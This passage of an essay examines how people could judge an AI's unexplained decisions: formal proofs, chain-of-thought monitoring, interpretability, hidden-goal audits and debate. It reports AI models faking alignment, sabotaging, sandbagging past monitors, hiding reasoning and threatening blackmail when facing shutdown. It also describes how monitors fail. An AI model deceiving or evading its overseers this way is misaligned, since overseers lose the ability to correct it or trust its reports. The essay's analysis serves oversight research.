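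Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such reasons. First, engineers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. Second, they can vary the assumptions to see whether the results hold. Third, they can look at how often similar methods have succeeded or failed. Fourth, experts can judge whether the model fits what they know about the subject. Weather forecasting has all four. A forecaster can't retrace the billions of steps behind tomorrow's forecast, but she can compare thousands of past forecasts with the weather that followed.

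This is a serious reply to the view that people must know an AI's reasons before they can trust it. An explanation is only one way to judge whether a decision is likely to be right, and current models sometimes give persuasive but unfaithful explanations, which can be a worse guide than a good record. If a superintelligence had accurately forecast ten thousand disease outbreaks, a health ministry would be foolish to ignore its next forecast just because nobody could follow the calculation.

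Closing every laboratory in the country is different, because it is rare, new and irreversible. Officials have no earlier closures on this scale to check the decision against. They can test whether the AI would still close the laboratories in other circumstances only by using simulations, which it might recognise. Experts can't compare its model of the danger with their own knowledge if it won't share the model. If officials later conclude that the AI was wrong, they can't undo the deaths of patients who died because hospitals couldn't identify their infections.

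A defender could answer that the closure came from the same process as the AI's successful forecasts, so it inherits their reliability. Whether it does depends on how people describe the process, which is an old difficulty for theories that base justification on reliability. The process has a record of ten thousand successes if it is described as "decisions by this AI", but no record if it is described as "decisions by this AI to shut down a national institution without explanation". To choose between these descriptions, the officials would need to know whether the AI made both kinds of decision in the same way and for the same ends. They can't learn this from the forecasts, since an AI might produce accurate ones in order to earn trust for something else.

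People could still build a track record from actions more like the one in question. Suppose the AI had previously closed 40 individual laboratories for a week each, without explanation, and inspectors had found a serious danger in every one. By the rule of three, the officials could be 95% confident that fewer than about 7.5% of such closures were needless. That would be a good reason to leave a forty-first laboratory shut for a week, but a much weaker reason to accept the closure of all laboratories at once. Closing them all would cause far more deaths if it were a mistake, and it would also remove the laboratories that inspectors had used to check the AI's earlier decisions.

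## Checks that work without the reasons

A track record is weak evidence about an act unlike anything in it, and inspectors often approve work they can't evaluate. Some claims avoid both problems because they come with a certificate, which is evidence that a weaker party can check without knowing how anyone found it. If an AI could supply a certificate that its act was good, people wouldn't need its reasons to judge the act.

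### Certificates

According to a story that the mathematician Eric Temple Bell told, Frank Nelson Cole gave a lecture in 1903 without saying a word. He worked out 2^67 − 1 on the blackboard, then multiplied two other numbers by hand:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

The results matched, and Cole sat down to applause. Mathematicians had known for decades that this number had factors, but nobody had found them. Cole later said the search had taken him the Sundays of three years, but anyone could check his answer within an hour by multiplying.

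His audience didn't learn how he had found the factors, and they didn't have to trust him, because wrong factors would have given a different product. Barring slips in the arithmetic, the numbers match if and only if the claim is true. A persuasive explanation is weaker evidence, because it might sound equally good if the claim were false.

Some true claims have no short proof. A school can prove that its exams fit into five days by producing a timetable. To prove that they don't fit, it would have to rule out every possible timetable, and no known method always gives a short proof of that. An AI that closed the laboratories might be able to show the danger it had found. But its defenders would also want to know that no milder measure would have worked, which, like proving that the exams don't fit, means ruling out every alternative.

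A certificate also doesn't show an AI's motive. Banks protect some of their messages with numbers that are very hard to factorise. An AI that factorised one could prove it by showing the factors, but the bank still wouldn't know whether the AI meant to rob it or warn it.

### Interactive and zero-knowledge proofs

A judge who can ask questions can check more than one who only reads documents. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed this idea in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a judge asks a more powerful but untrusted prover unpredictable questions until the judge is convinced.

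The usual illustration involves a colour-blind judge and two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. The prover claims that the balls differ, but they look the same to the judge. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The prover has to say whether she swapped them. If the balls really differ in colour, he is right every time. If they are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of surviving 20 rounds is

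(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million.

After 20 correct answers, the judge can be almost certain that the prover can tell the balls apart. She still doesn't know which ball is red, or even that they differ in colour. Goldwasser and colleagues called a proof zero-knowledge if the judge learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Their test is whether she could have produced the record of the conversation on her own. Here she could, because she always knows whether she swapped the balls and could have written down the right answers. For the same reason, the record won't convince anyone who suspects her of inventing it.

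The game has an exact mathematical counterpart, which Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson described in 1986. Take two networks, each made of dots joined by lines. The prover claims that no renaming of the dots would turn one network into the other. The judge secretly picks a network, scrambles the names of its dots and asks which one she started from. If the claim is true, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If it is false, the scrambled copy could have come from either network, so he has to guess. As with the exam timetable, the prover is claiming that something doesn't exist, and the judge can establish this by questioning him even though nobody knows a form of short written proof that always works. Adi Shamir later proved that a judge with modest computing power can check a vast range of claims this way, including whether a player can force a win in many complex games.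 Researchers have borrowed the idea for debates between AIs in front of a human judge.

Goldreich and colleagues also showed that, under standard assumptions about encryption, a prover can demonstrate any claim that has a short certificate while keeping the certificate secret. This weakens the excuse that an explanation would be dangerous, which is one of the better excuses for silence. Suppose the power system's login recorder puts an unforgeable digital signature on every entry. The AI that shut itself down could prove that it holds a signed entry showing an unauthorised login, without revealing which machine the intruders had reached.

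The check would have proved only that the entry recording the login exists. The login might have been an engineer's mistake, and an AI that had stolen the recorder's signing key could have written the entry itself. The judge's test also depends on keeping her coin tosses secret. A cheat who could see behind her back in a mirror would pass all 20 rounds even if the balls were identical, and a superintelligence might be able to spy on the officials through every camera and computer they used.

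### Mathematics in 2026 as a test

Lean, the language used for the Riemann hypothesis proof, applies the same principle to mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to understand the proof or trust its author. This method had its first large trial in 2026, when AI systems began producing important proofs faster than mathematicians could read them.

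The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only barely faster than n, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, it falls below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this by constructing ever larger arrangements of points that have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, with the same δ above zero for all of them.

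Nobody can check the disproof of the unit distance conjecture by drawing the points and counting the unit distances. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, gives a simplified proof in which δ is about 6 × 10^−38, so the extra factor n^δ reaches 2 only when the number of points has more than 10^36 digits.

The nine mathematicians checked the result by reading and understanding the model's argument. They also simplified it. The model's construction used many primes at once, and Will Sawin saw that one was enough. Thomas Bloom called the original proof completely valid but said people had significantly improved it. Victor Wang thought the checking had gone smoothly because the digested argument was only a few pages long, and he thought participants might have been less willing to go through a longer one. Melanie Matchett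 Wood warned that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one.

Checking in Lean should remove that danger, but early attempts on the same result exposed others. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes an automated system that needed number theory nobody had yet written in Lean. It filled the gap with placeholder structures that passed the checker but proved nothing. For example, a programmer who defined a "safe laboratory" as any laboratory could prove that every laboratory in the country is safe. Lean would accept the proof because the conclusion follows from the definition.

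Park takes the case from *LeanMarathon* (2026). Zhang, Sun and colleagues regard a valid proof of a theorem nobody intended as the most serious failure in this kind of work. Their system therefore has an AI agent whose only job is to compare each target statement with the original before other agents start proving it. The system formalised all seven target theorems from two papers on problems by Erdős.

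Logical Intelligence completed a different formalisation of the unit distance result eight days after OpenAI's announcement. Its *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) explains that the 33,087-line formalisation assumes two deep theorems from the 1960s. Lean confirmed only that the result follows if those theorems are true as written. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, found errors in how the first version stated them, and the company's AI corrected the statements. Lean's kernel couldn't have caught these errors because it can't compare an assumption with a textbook.

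Others have since gone further. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* gives a proof with no gaps that uses only Lean's standard axioms, but the result is weaker, without a fixed gain in the exponent. The GitHub user plby describes *Erdos90* as a formal proof of OpenAI's counterexample, though their summary doesn't list the proof's assumptions.

Even one word in a formal statement can matter. Lean's public challenge to prove the result, *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, specifies ordinary straight-line distance because Lean's default distance between pairs of numbers is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. By that default measure, every point on the left side of a unit square is one unit from every point on the right side. Placing half of n points on each side would give at least n²/4 pairs one unit apart. Lean would certify this one-line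 refutation, even though the statement it refutes is not Erdős's conjecture.

These problems grew with the volume of work. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October, released 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

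OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. At the end of November, there was still no independent verdict on the whole collection.

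Formal proofs have worked better where mathematicians agree on what a theorem states and have examined the result. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that experts accepted Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines that a swarm of AI agents wrote in 11 days. Independent experts were also satisfied with a start-up's formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. The start-up says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. Meta claimed in May to have formalised 26 textbooks, but its work was full of errors.

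A Lean proof can also certify a theorem without certifying the explanation that comes with it. In September, OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof for a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean code often imposes stronger conditions than the written proof does, so it doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Anders Hansen, who led the team behind the paper, still thinks the code reflects a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Anyone who reads the written proof to learn why the theorem is true may therefore be studying an argument that no computer has checked. This resembles the unfaithful explanations that language models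 give, except that here the Lean proof still certifies the theorem even if the explanation is wrong.

People who hear that Lean has verified a result may also misunderstand which result it is. OpenAI's solution covers fluids under an external force, and the case without a force remains open. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) proposes a route to that case and proves each of its implications in Lean, but its code contains no Navier–Stokes object and represents the equations only through assumptions about sequences and functions.

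Without a certificate, outsiders have to rely on reputation. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, is mathematically sound, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examined it. If the company had a complete Lean version, it could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that Lean's kernel accepts that version, without releasing any of it.

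### Whether "this act was good" can be checked

Park wants AI systems that make consequential decisions to state their most important claims in a form that machines can check. He concedes that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or serve the wrong objective. David Dalrymple and colleagues had set out a more detailed proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect the world, with a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right.

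The power system suits this approach quite well because engineers have good equations for how electricity flows through a grid. They could require that no line ever carry more than its rated load. The AI could then supply a proof that its shutdown would keep every line within that limit, for any demand up to a stated maximum. The operators could check the proof without knowing the AI's reasons for the shutdown.

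They would know that the shutdown wouldn't burn out a line. To know that it was good, they would need a specification that also covered patients on ventilators and the damage intruders might do, and a model that predicted both. If they had such a model, the proof would still be only as reliable as the model:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is one in a million if the model it relies on is accurate, and engineers think there is a 5% chance that this model leaves out something important. They can conclude only that the risk of harm is no more than about 5%. A more rigorous proof wouldn't help, because almost all of the remaining doubt is about the model.

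Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols, while the threats people fear most involve things like human bodies and societies, which nobody can model in nearly enough detail. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the world's present state. A proof that closing the laboratories would save lives would need to cover how an unknown pathogen spreads, how hospitals cope and what frightened people do.

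Defenders of the proposal can reply that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting everything exactly, as long as the proof holds for all of them. Engineers do this when they design a bridge for any wind up to a certain speed. The reply works if the range is fairly narrow. If a model allows for every way an unknown pathogen might behave, some of those possibilities will be disastrous whether the laboratories are open or closed, and the AI won't be able to prove that either choice is safe.

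Writing the specification may be an even harder problem. An AI that searches for any action satisfying a formal rule may find one that meets the rule's wording but not its purpose. If the rule were that no pathogen may escape from a laboratory, the AI could close every laboratory and correctly prove that it had complied, while patients died of undiagnosed infections. When an AI misstated two textbook theorems in Lean, an expert caught the errors because he knew the correct statements. Errors in a specification of what is good for a country would be harder to catch, because it would be much longer and there is no textbook to compare it with.

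A proof that an AI will never do certain specific things would be valuable even without a complete definition of the good, so Dalrymple and colleagues don't need one. A country could demand proof that the AI will never unlock a containment room or cut power to an intensive care unit. People could agree on such rules and read them in full. But an action can comply with every rule and still be a disaster, so compliance is at best evidence that the AI did what its makers intended.

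### What undecidability rules out

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that there is a more basic obstacle. Their argument builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that the halting problem is undecidable. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. A problem is undecidable if no single procedure answers every case correctly.

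Suppose a program called Harm could always tell whether a given program would harm people. For any harmless program T and any input, someone could write a new program that runs T on that input and harms people if T ever stops. The new program would harm people exactly when T stops, so Harm could be used to determine whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T and input, so Harm can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people can't guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, because it could in principle run any program.

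The proof is sound, but it concerns a procedure that must give the right answer for every possible program. Many individual programs are easy to judge. For example, a program that only prints one word will certainly stop. A checker could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "can't tell", and officials could allow only the programs it labels "safe". Undecidability implies that this would exclude some safe programs, which may be acceptable.

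Programmers can also write software to be easier to verify, for instance by setting a fixed limit on how many times each step may repeat. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a proof that the core of an operating system called seL4, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. They succeeded partly because they designed the code with the proof in mind. Someone given an arbitrary program of that length might never manage such a proof.

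In a scheme that the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s, whoever supplies a program must attach a proof that it is safe, and the recipient only has to check the proof. Finding a proof may be impossible in some cases, but checking a finished one always takes a finite number of steps. A superintelligence that wanted officials to trust its programs could find the proofs for them. If it refused, they could decline to run the programs, provided they still had the power to do so.

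This is little help with current AI systems, which developers train rather than write line by line. Nobody knows how to prove much about the behaviour of a network with billions of weights, because there are so many possible inputs and it is hard to state what a harmful output would be. The halting problem isn't the obstacle, since such a network computes each output in a limited number of steps. Officials judging the closure of the laboratories have a finite list of locked doors and cancelled orders to assess, rather than all the programs an AI might run. Alfonseca and colleagues could treat "harms people" as a property that a program either has or lacks, but the officials would have to define it for that list before they could prove anything.

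## Getting at the reasons without the AI's cooperation

Officials who can't prove that closing the laboratories was good could still try to find out why the AI closed them. They could read any notes it wrote while working or examine the neural network that made the decision, either of which might reveal its motive. They could also ask other AIs to debate whether the closure was right, but this can produce only a justification, which may have had nothing to do with the AI's decision.

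### Reading the AI's notes

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning may remain on record even if the answer gives no reasons. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it gives people a rare chance to notice that an AI intends to misbehave.

Part of their argument is about how these models work. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, information passes once through a fixed stack of layers, and it can get from the later layers back to the earlier ones only through the text the model has already written. Any sufficiently long chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through that text, which serves as the model's working memory. If such a model needed hundreds of steps to plan the closure, it would have had to write some of them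 down. Models also tend to reason in text when they don't need to, but they could lose that habit.

During training, developers reward answers that look helpful and harmless. If they don't reward or penalize the chain of thought as well, the model has much less incentive to tidy it up. This fits Young's finding that models mentioned planted hints far more often in their reasoning than in their answers. In their chains of thought, some models have written "Let's hack" while cheating on a task, and others have revealed that they were only pretending to share their developers' goals. The chain of thought can therefore be evidence of a motive before the model has done anything wrong.

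Korbak and colleagues also explain how people could lose this evidence. If developers train the chain of thought itself to look harmless, it becomes less trustworthy. Training that rewards only correct results may make the text drift from readable English. New designs may let models do more of their reasoning internally, and a model that detects that people are reading its notes may learn to leave its plans out. Korbak and colleagues warn that harmless-looking notes are not strong evidence of safety if the model could have done the harmful reasoning without writing it down.

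Suppose investigators start with even odds that the AI had a good motive for closing the laboratories, and that an AI with a good motive would write something incriminating in its notes 1% of the time. If an AI with a bad motive would do so 60% of the time, notes with nothing incriminating raise the chance of a good motive to 71%. If an AI with a bad motive would do so only 10% of the time, they raise it to just 52%. An incriminating passage would be strong evidence either way, lowering the chance of a good motive to 2% at the 60% rate and 9% at the 10% rate.

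Investigators therefore need to know how much they could learn from a model's notes. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that are easy to apply: legibility, roughly whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains the reasoning the answer required. A model could score well on both in its honest work and still leave a plot out of its notes.

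When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without being detected. It could also sometimes complete sabotage tasks without alerting the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing a second meaning in ordinary-looking text.

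OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade. But the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that the system card, the longer technical report on the model, also describes a drop on the company's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of the decrease as "substantial".

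A model can be well behaved and still hard to monitor, because monitorability concerns how much its notes would reveal if it misbehaved. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But if Astra did violate one, someone reading its notes would be less likely to find out than if Sol violated one.

Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can pass information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

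Even without such designs, the argument from working memory gets weaker as AI improves. It applies only to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and more capable models can do harder tasks without writing anything out. A superintelligence might plan the closure of every laboratory in a country as easily as current models add two small numbers, and it would presumably also know who could read any notes it did write.

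If the officials did find sincere notes, they would learn the AI's motive but not whether it was right. An AI that wrote "the sample in building four is leaking" meant well but may have misread a sensor. Inspectors could still check the building for a leak.

### Asking the network what it knows

If an AI leaves no useful notes, people may still be able to examine its network. In the withdrawal case, the operators might have a copy of it on disk. Nobody can read its billions of weights directly, so researchers have considered training an added part, called a reporter, to answer questions about what the rest of the network has worked out.

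Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault to show why it is hard to get at an AI's reasons without its cooperation. The AI operates machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the owners approve the series whose predicted video looks best. They would approve a plan that stops a thief, but also one that lets the thief take the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there.

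To predict the video correctly, the network must in some sense have worked out that the camera would show something false. The owners want the reporter to tell them this. They can train the reporter on simple cases where they know what happened, and hope it will stay honest in cases they can't follow.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. Christiano and colleagues call them the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator puts what the network has worked out about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. In the simple cases people's beliefs are correct, so the two reporters agree. But if a sophisticated plan fakes the video, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

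Training is not guaranteed to produce the direct translator. If the owners mislabel even a few of the simple cases, training will favour the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes. Even if they install more cameras, a more capable AI might find a plan that fools every camera.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, later offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* discusses one proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator says the diamond is safe whether the video is real or fake, so its answers vary too little. But a reporter could pass this test without being any more honest by picking at random among the situations that would fit the video.

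The Center also explored a method that doesn't need a reporter. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* still proposes to distinguish a real diamond from a faked video, but by detecting when the network reaches its prediction in an unusual way. This might work for a vault that has had thousands of ordinary nights. But closing every laboratory in a country would probably involve unusual processing whether the AI meant well or not, so the officials would learn little from an alarm.

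Christiano and colleagues deliberately ask about facts, such as where the diamond is, and not about what the AI is trying to do. An honest reporter could tell the officials whether a pathogen was leaking, which would help them decide whether the closure was justified. Training a reporter to identify motives would be harder, because people can be sure where a diamond is in a simple case but are rarely sure why an AI acted. They would have to label the training cases with their best guesses, and a reporter could do well in training by learning to reproduce those guesses. An official who asked it why the laboratories had closed might then hear the explanation he already found most plausible.

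### Searching for a hidden goal

Researchers can be sure of a model's goal if they trained it into the model themselves. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to give whatever answers it believed automated rating systems would score highly, including answers that exploited those systems' errors. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this objective. Three teams found it, but the fourth failed to find it when it could talk to the model but had no access to its network or training data.

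In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran similar audits on a larger scale and had an AI do the investigating. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigating AI questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any of the ten was right.

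With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another AI to write many varied texts for the model to continue, without the usual conversation format. Tools that examined the network's internal activity did less well. They raised success from about 40% to 47% on average for a group of models that were easier to audit, but made almost no difference for a harder group. One tool, which altered the network's activity to make the model more honest, reduced success across all the models to 22.3%.

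Investigators of a superintelligence would have a harder job. The investigator in this experiment knew that each model was hiding something, and it was probably more capable than the models it questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues could also check its guesses against the behaviour they had planted. If investigators found nothing suspicious in the AI that closed the laboratories, they couldn't tell whether it had no hidden goal or had one they missed. The audits also looked for patterns of behaviour, but the motive for a single act may not be part of any pattern.

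A newer technique comes closer to showing what influences a model at a particular moment. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer of a network, they measured how a small change in its activity would affect the last layer, which determines the model's words. They averaged this over a thousand texts to separate what the activity generally disposes the model to say from what it says in one text. They could then translate the activity at any point into a list of words the model was disposed to say, whether or not it ever wrote them.

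Such a list could be a by-product of reasoning that happens elsewhere in the network, so the researchers also tested whether changing the network's activity would change its answer. They asked the model Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" was in neither the question nor the answer, but it appeared on the list. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. This is good evidence that the pattern helped cause the answer. Motives are also causes, so the same kind of test might help identify them.

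Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes several uses of the technique in safety tests. One model had learned to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary requests its output looked unremarkable, but its list included "secretly" and "fraud". In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It didn't blackmail him. But "fake" and "fictional" were on its list before it had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed the patterns connected with the suspicion that the scenario was fake, it sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good behaviour alone would have suggested a better motive than it may have had.

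Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on another model, but Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the technique is sufficient for monitoring. It mainly captures concepts that correspond to a single token. Much of a model's well-practised processing doesn't use these patterns, so the technique might miss a harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough.

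The technique also produces words without showing how they are related. Suppose investigators examined the AI that closed the laboratories and found "pathogen", "release" and "hospital". An AI would have those words in mind whether it wanted to prevent a release or was planning one. A word like "secretly" would be more revealing, though an AI protecting an informant might have that in mind too.

A superintelligence could defeat the technique in other ways. Current models learn mostly from human writing, which may be why so much of their reasoning corresponds to human words. A superintelligence might rely on concepts that nobody has a word for, like the antifungal in Conitzer's story about the ants. It might also control what investigators see. Claude can already bring a concept to mind when asked, but it is worse at suppressing one. A concept it has been told to avoid still shows up more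 than one nobody has mentioned. A far more capable AI might not have this weakness.

### Having other AIs argue about the act

Officials who can't discover the motive could focus on whether the closure was justified. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AIs debate a question in front of a human judge. Each AI is rewarded only for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The researchers hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one.

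A debate can also reduce a question that is too hard for the judge to one the judge can answer. Suppose one AI argues that closing the laboratories prevented an epidemic, because a freezer had failed and its contents had thawed. The other denies that the freezer failed. The first cites an alarm at 2 a.m., and the second replies that the alarm came from a different freezer. An official can settle the point by reading a serial number. As with interactive proofs, a judge with modest computing power can provably decide much harder questions this way, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

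In practice, a dishonest debater can exploit its opponent's limits by breaking a false claim into many smaller claims that are each too difficult to check. The opponent may know that at least one of them must be false but be unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has arisen in experiments where no one set out to produce it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules to deal with this. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither AI can find it, the estimator can give the smaller claims low probabilities,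 and the prover can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is wrong. The estimator therefore wins on average, and it needs only about as much computing power as the prover.

These rules also defeat some honest arguments. Suppose the case for the closure depends on 100 independent claims, all of which must be true. If each has a probability of 99.9%, the whole case has a probability of about 90%, but if each has a probability of 99%, that falls to 37%. No judge could reliably tell 99.9% from 99%, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts must not greatly change the conclusion. (They later corrected an error in how the original version of their main theorem defined stability.) A prover with only unstable arguments will tend to lose even if its claim is true. A superintelligence that had inferred a danger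 from faint patterns in millions of records might have been right for reasons that no debater could defend under these rules.

Neither debater has to know why the silent AI acted. If the debate establishes that a freezer had failed and that closing every laboratory was the safest response, the officials have a justification for the closure. But the AI may not have known about the freezer. The debaters could also argue about its motive, but without its notes or evidence from its network they would be guessing.

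The officials have to decide whether to keep the laboratories closed, which depends mainly on the justification, and whether to leave the AI in control of the door locks, which depends much more on the motive. Winning a debate about the freezer would do little to settle the second decision.

### How well weaker judges do

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one true and one false, in three short turns each. Human judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the subject.

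Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single AI adviser arguing for one of the statements made no real difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But a judge who tossed a coin would have been right half the time. If a judge with 57.6% accuracy decided that the closure was justified, officials who began with even odds should end up only about 58% confident. Groups that combined their judgements in a weighted vote did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

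AI judges benefited less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. Most of the other settings showed no comparable gain.

Carro and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments, in which debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and helped less when the judge could see it too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that some of the gains came from debaters finding relevant evidence, rather than from judges checking claims better. Debaters could help the officials in the same way if they could read laboratory records that nobody else had time to read. They could help much less if only the silent AI knew what it had found.

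In all these experiments, the gap between judge and debater was far smaller than the gap between a person and a superintelligence. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent, and used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, to measure their skill. If the overseer has rating G in a game and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

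P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent would win about one game in eleven. The researchers also related skill in each game to a model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking based on people's votes. They then estimated the chance of successful oversight when the AI under supervision is 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability:

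| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Detect a fault that another AI has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. At this gap, the judge would do barely better than guessing.

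These estimates already allow for overseeing in stages where that would help. People could use a trusted AI to supervise a slightly stronger one, then use that one to supervise the next. Each stage is easier because the gap is smaller, but every stage must succeed. If five stages each worked 90% of the time, all five would work only 59% of the time.

Engels and colleagues call their settings simplified. The models played roles the researchers assigned, and the estimates extend straight lines fitted to older models. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better in the main debate test, while more capable debaters didn't get better at fooling them. But the test assumed that the debaters really were opponents, and two advanced AIs might do better by cooperating to deceive the judge.

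### Judges that make the same mistakes

If one AI judge is unreliable, officials could consult several. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly approves 10% of harmful acts. If their mistakes are independent, they will unanimously approve only one in a thousand harmful acts. If they always make the same mistakes, they will unanimously approve one in ten, and the second and third judges add nothing.

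Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models share mistakes. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers started from a measure that allows for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, we expect both to be right on 81% of questions and both to be wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If two models with the same accuracy are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The researchers' version also accounts for whether the models give the same wrong answer and how confident they are in it.

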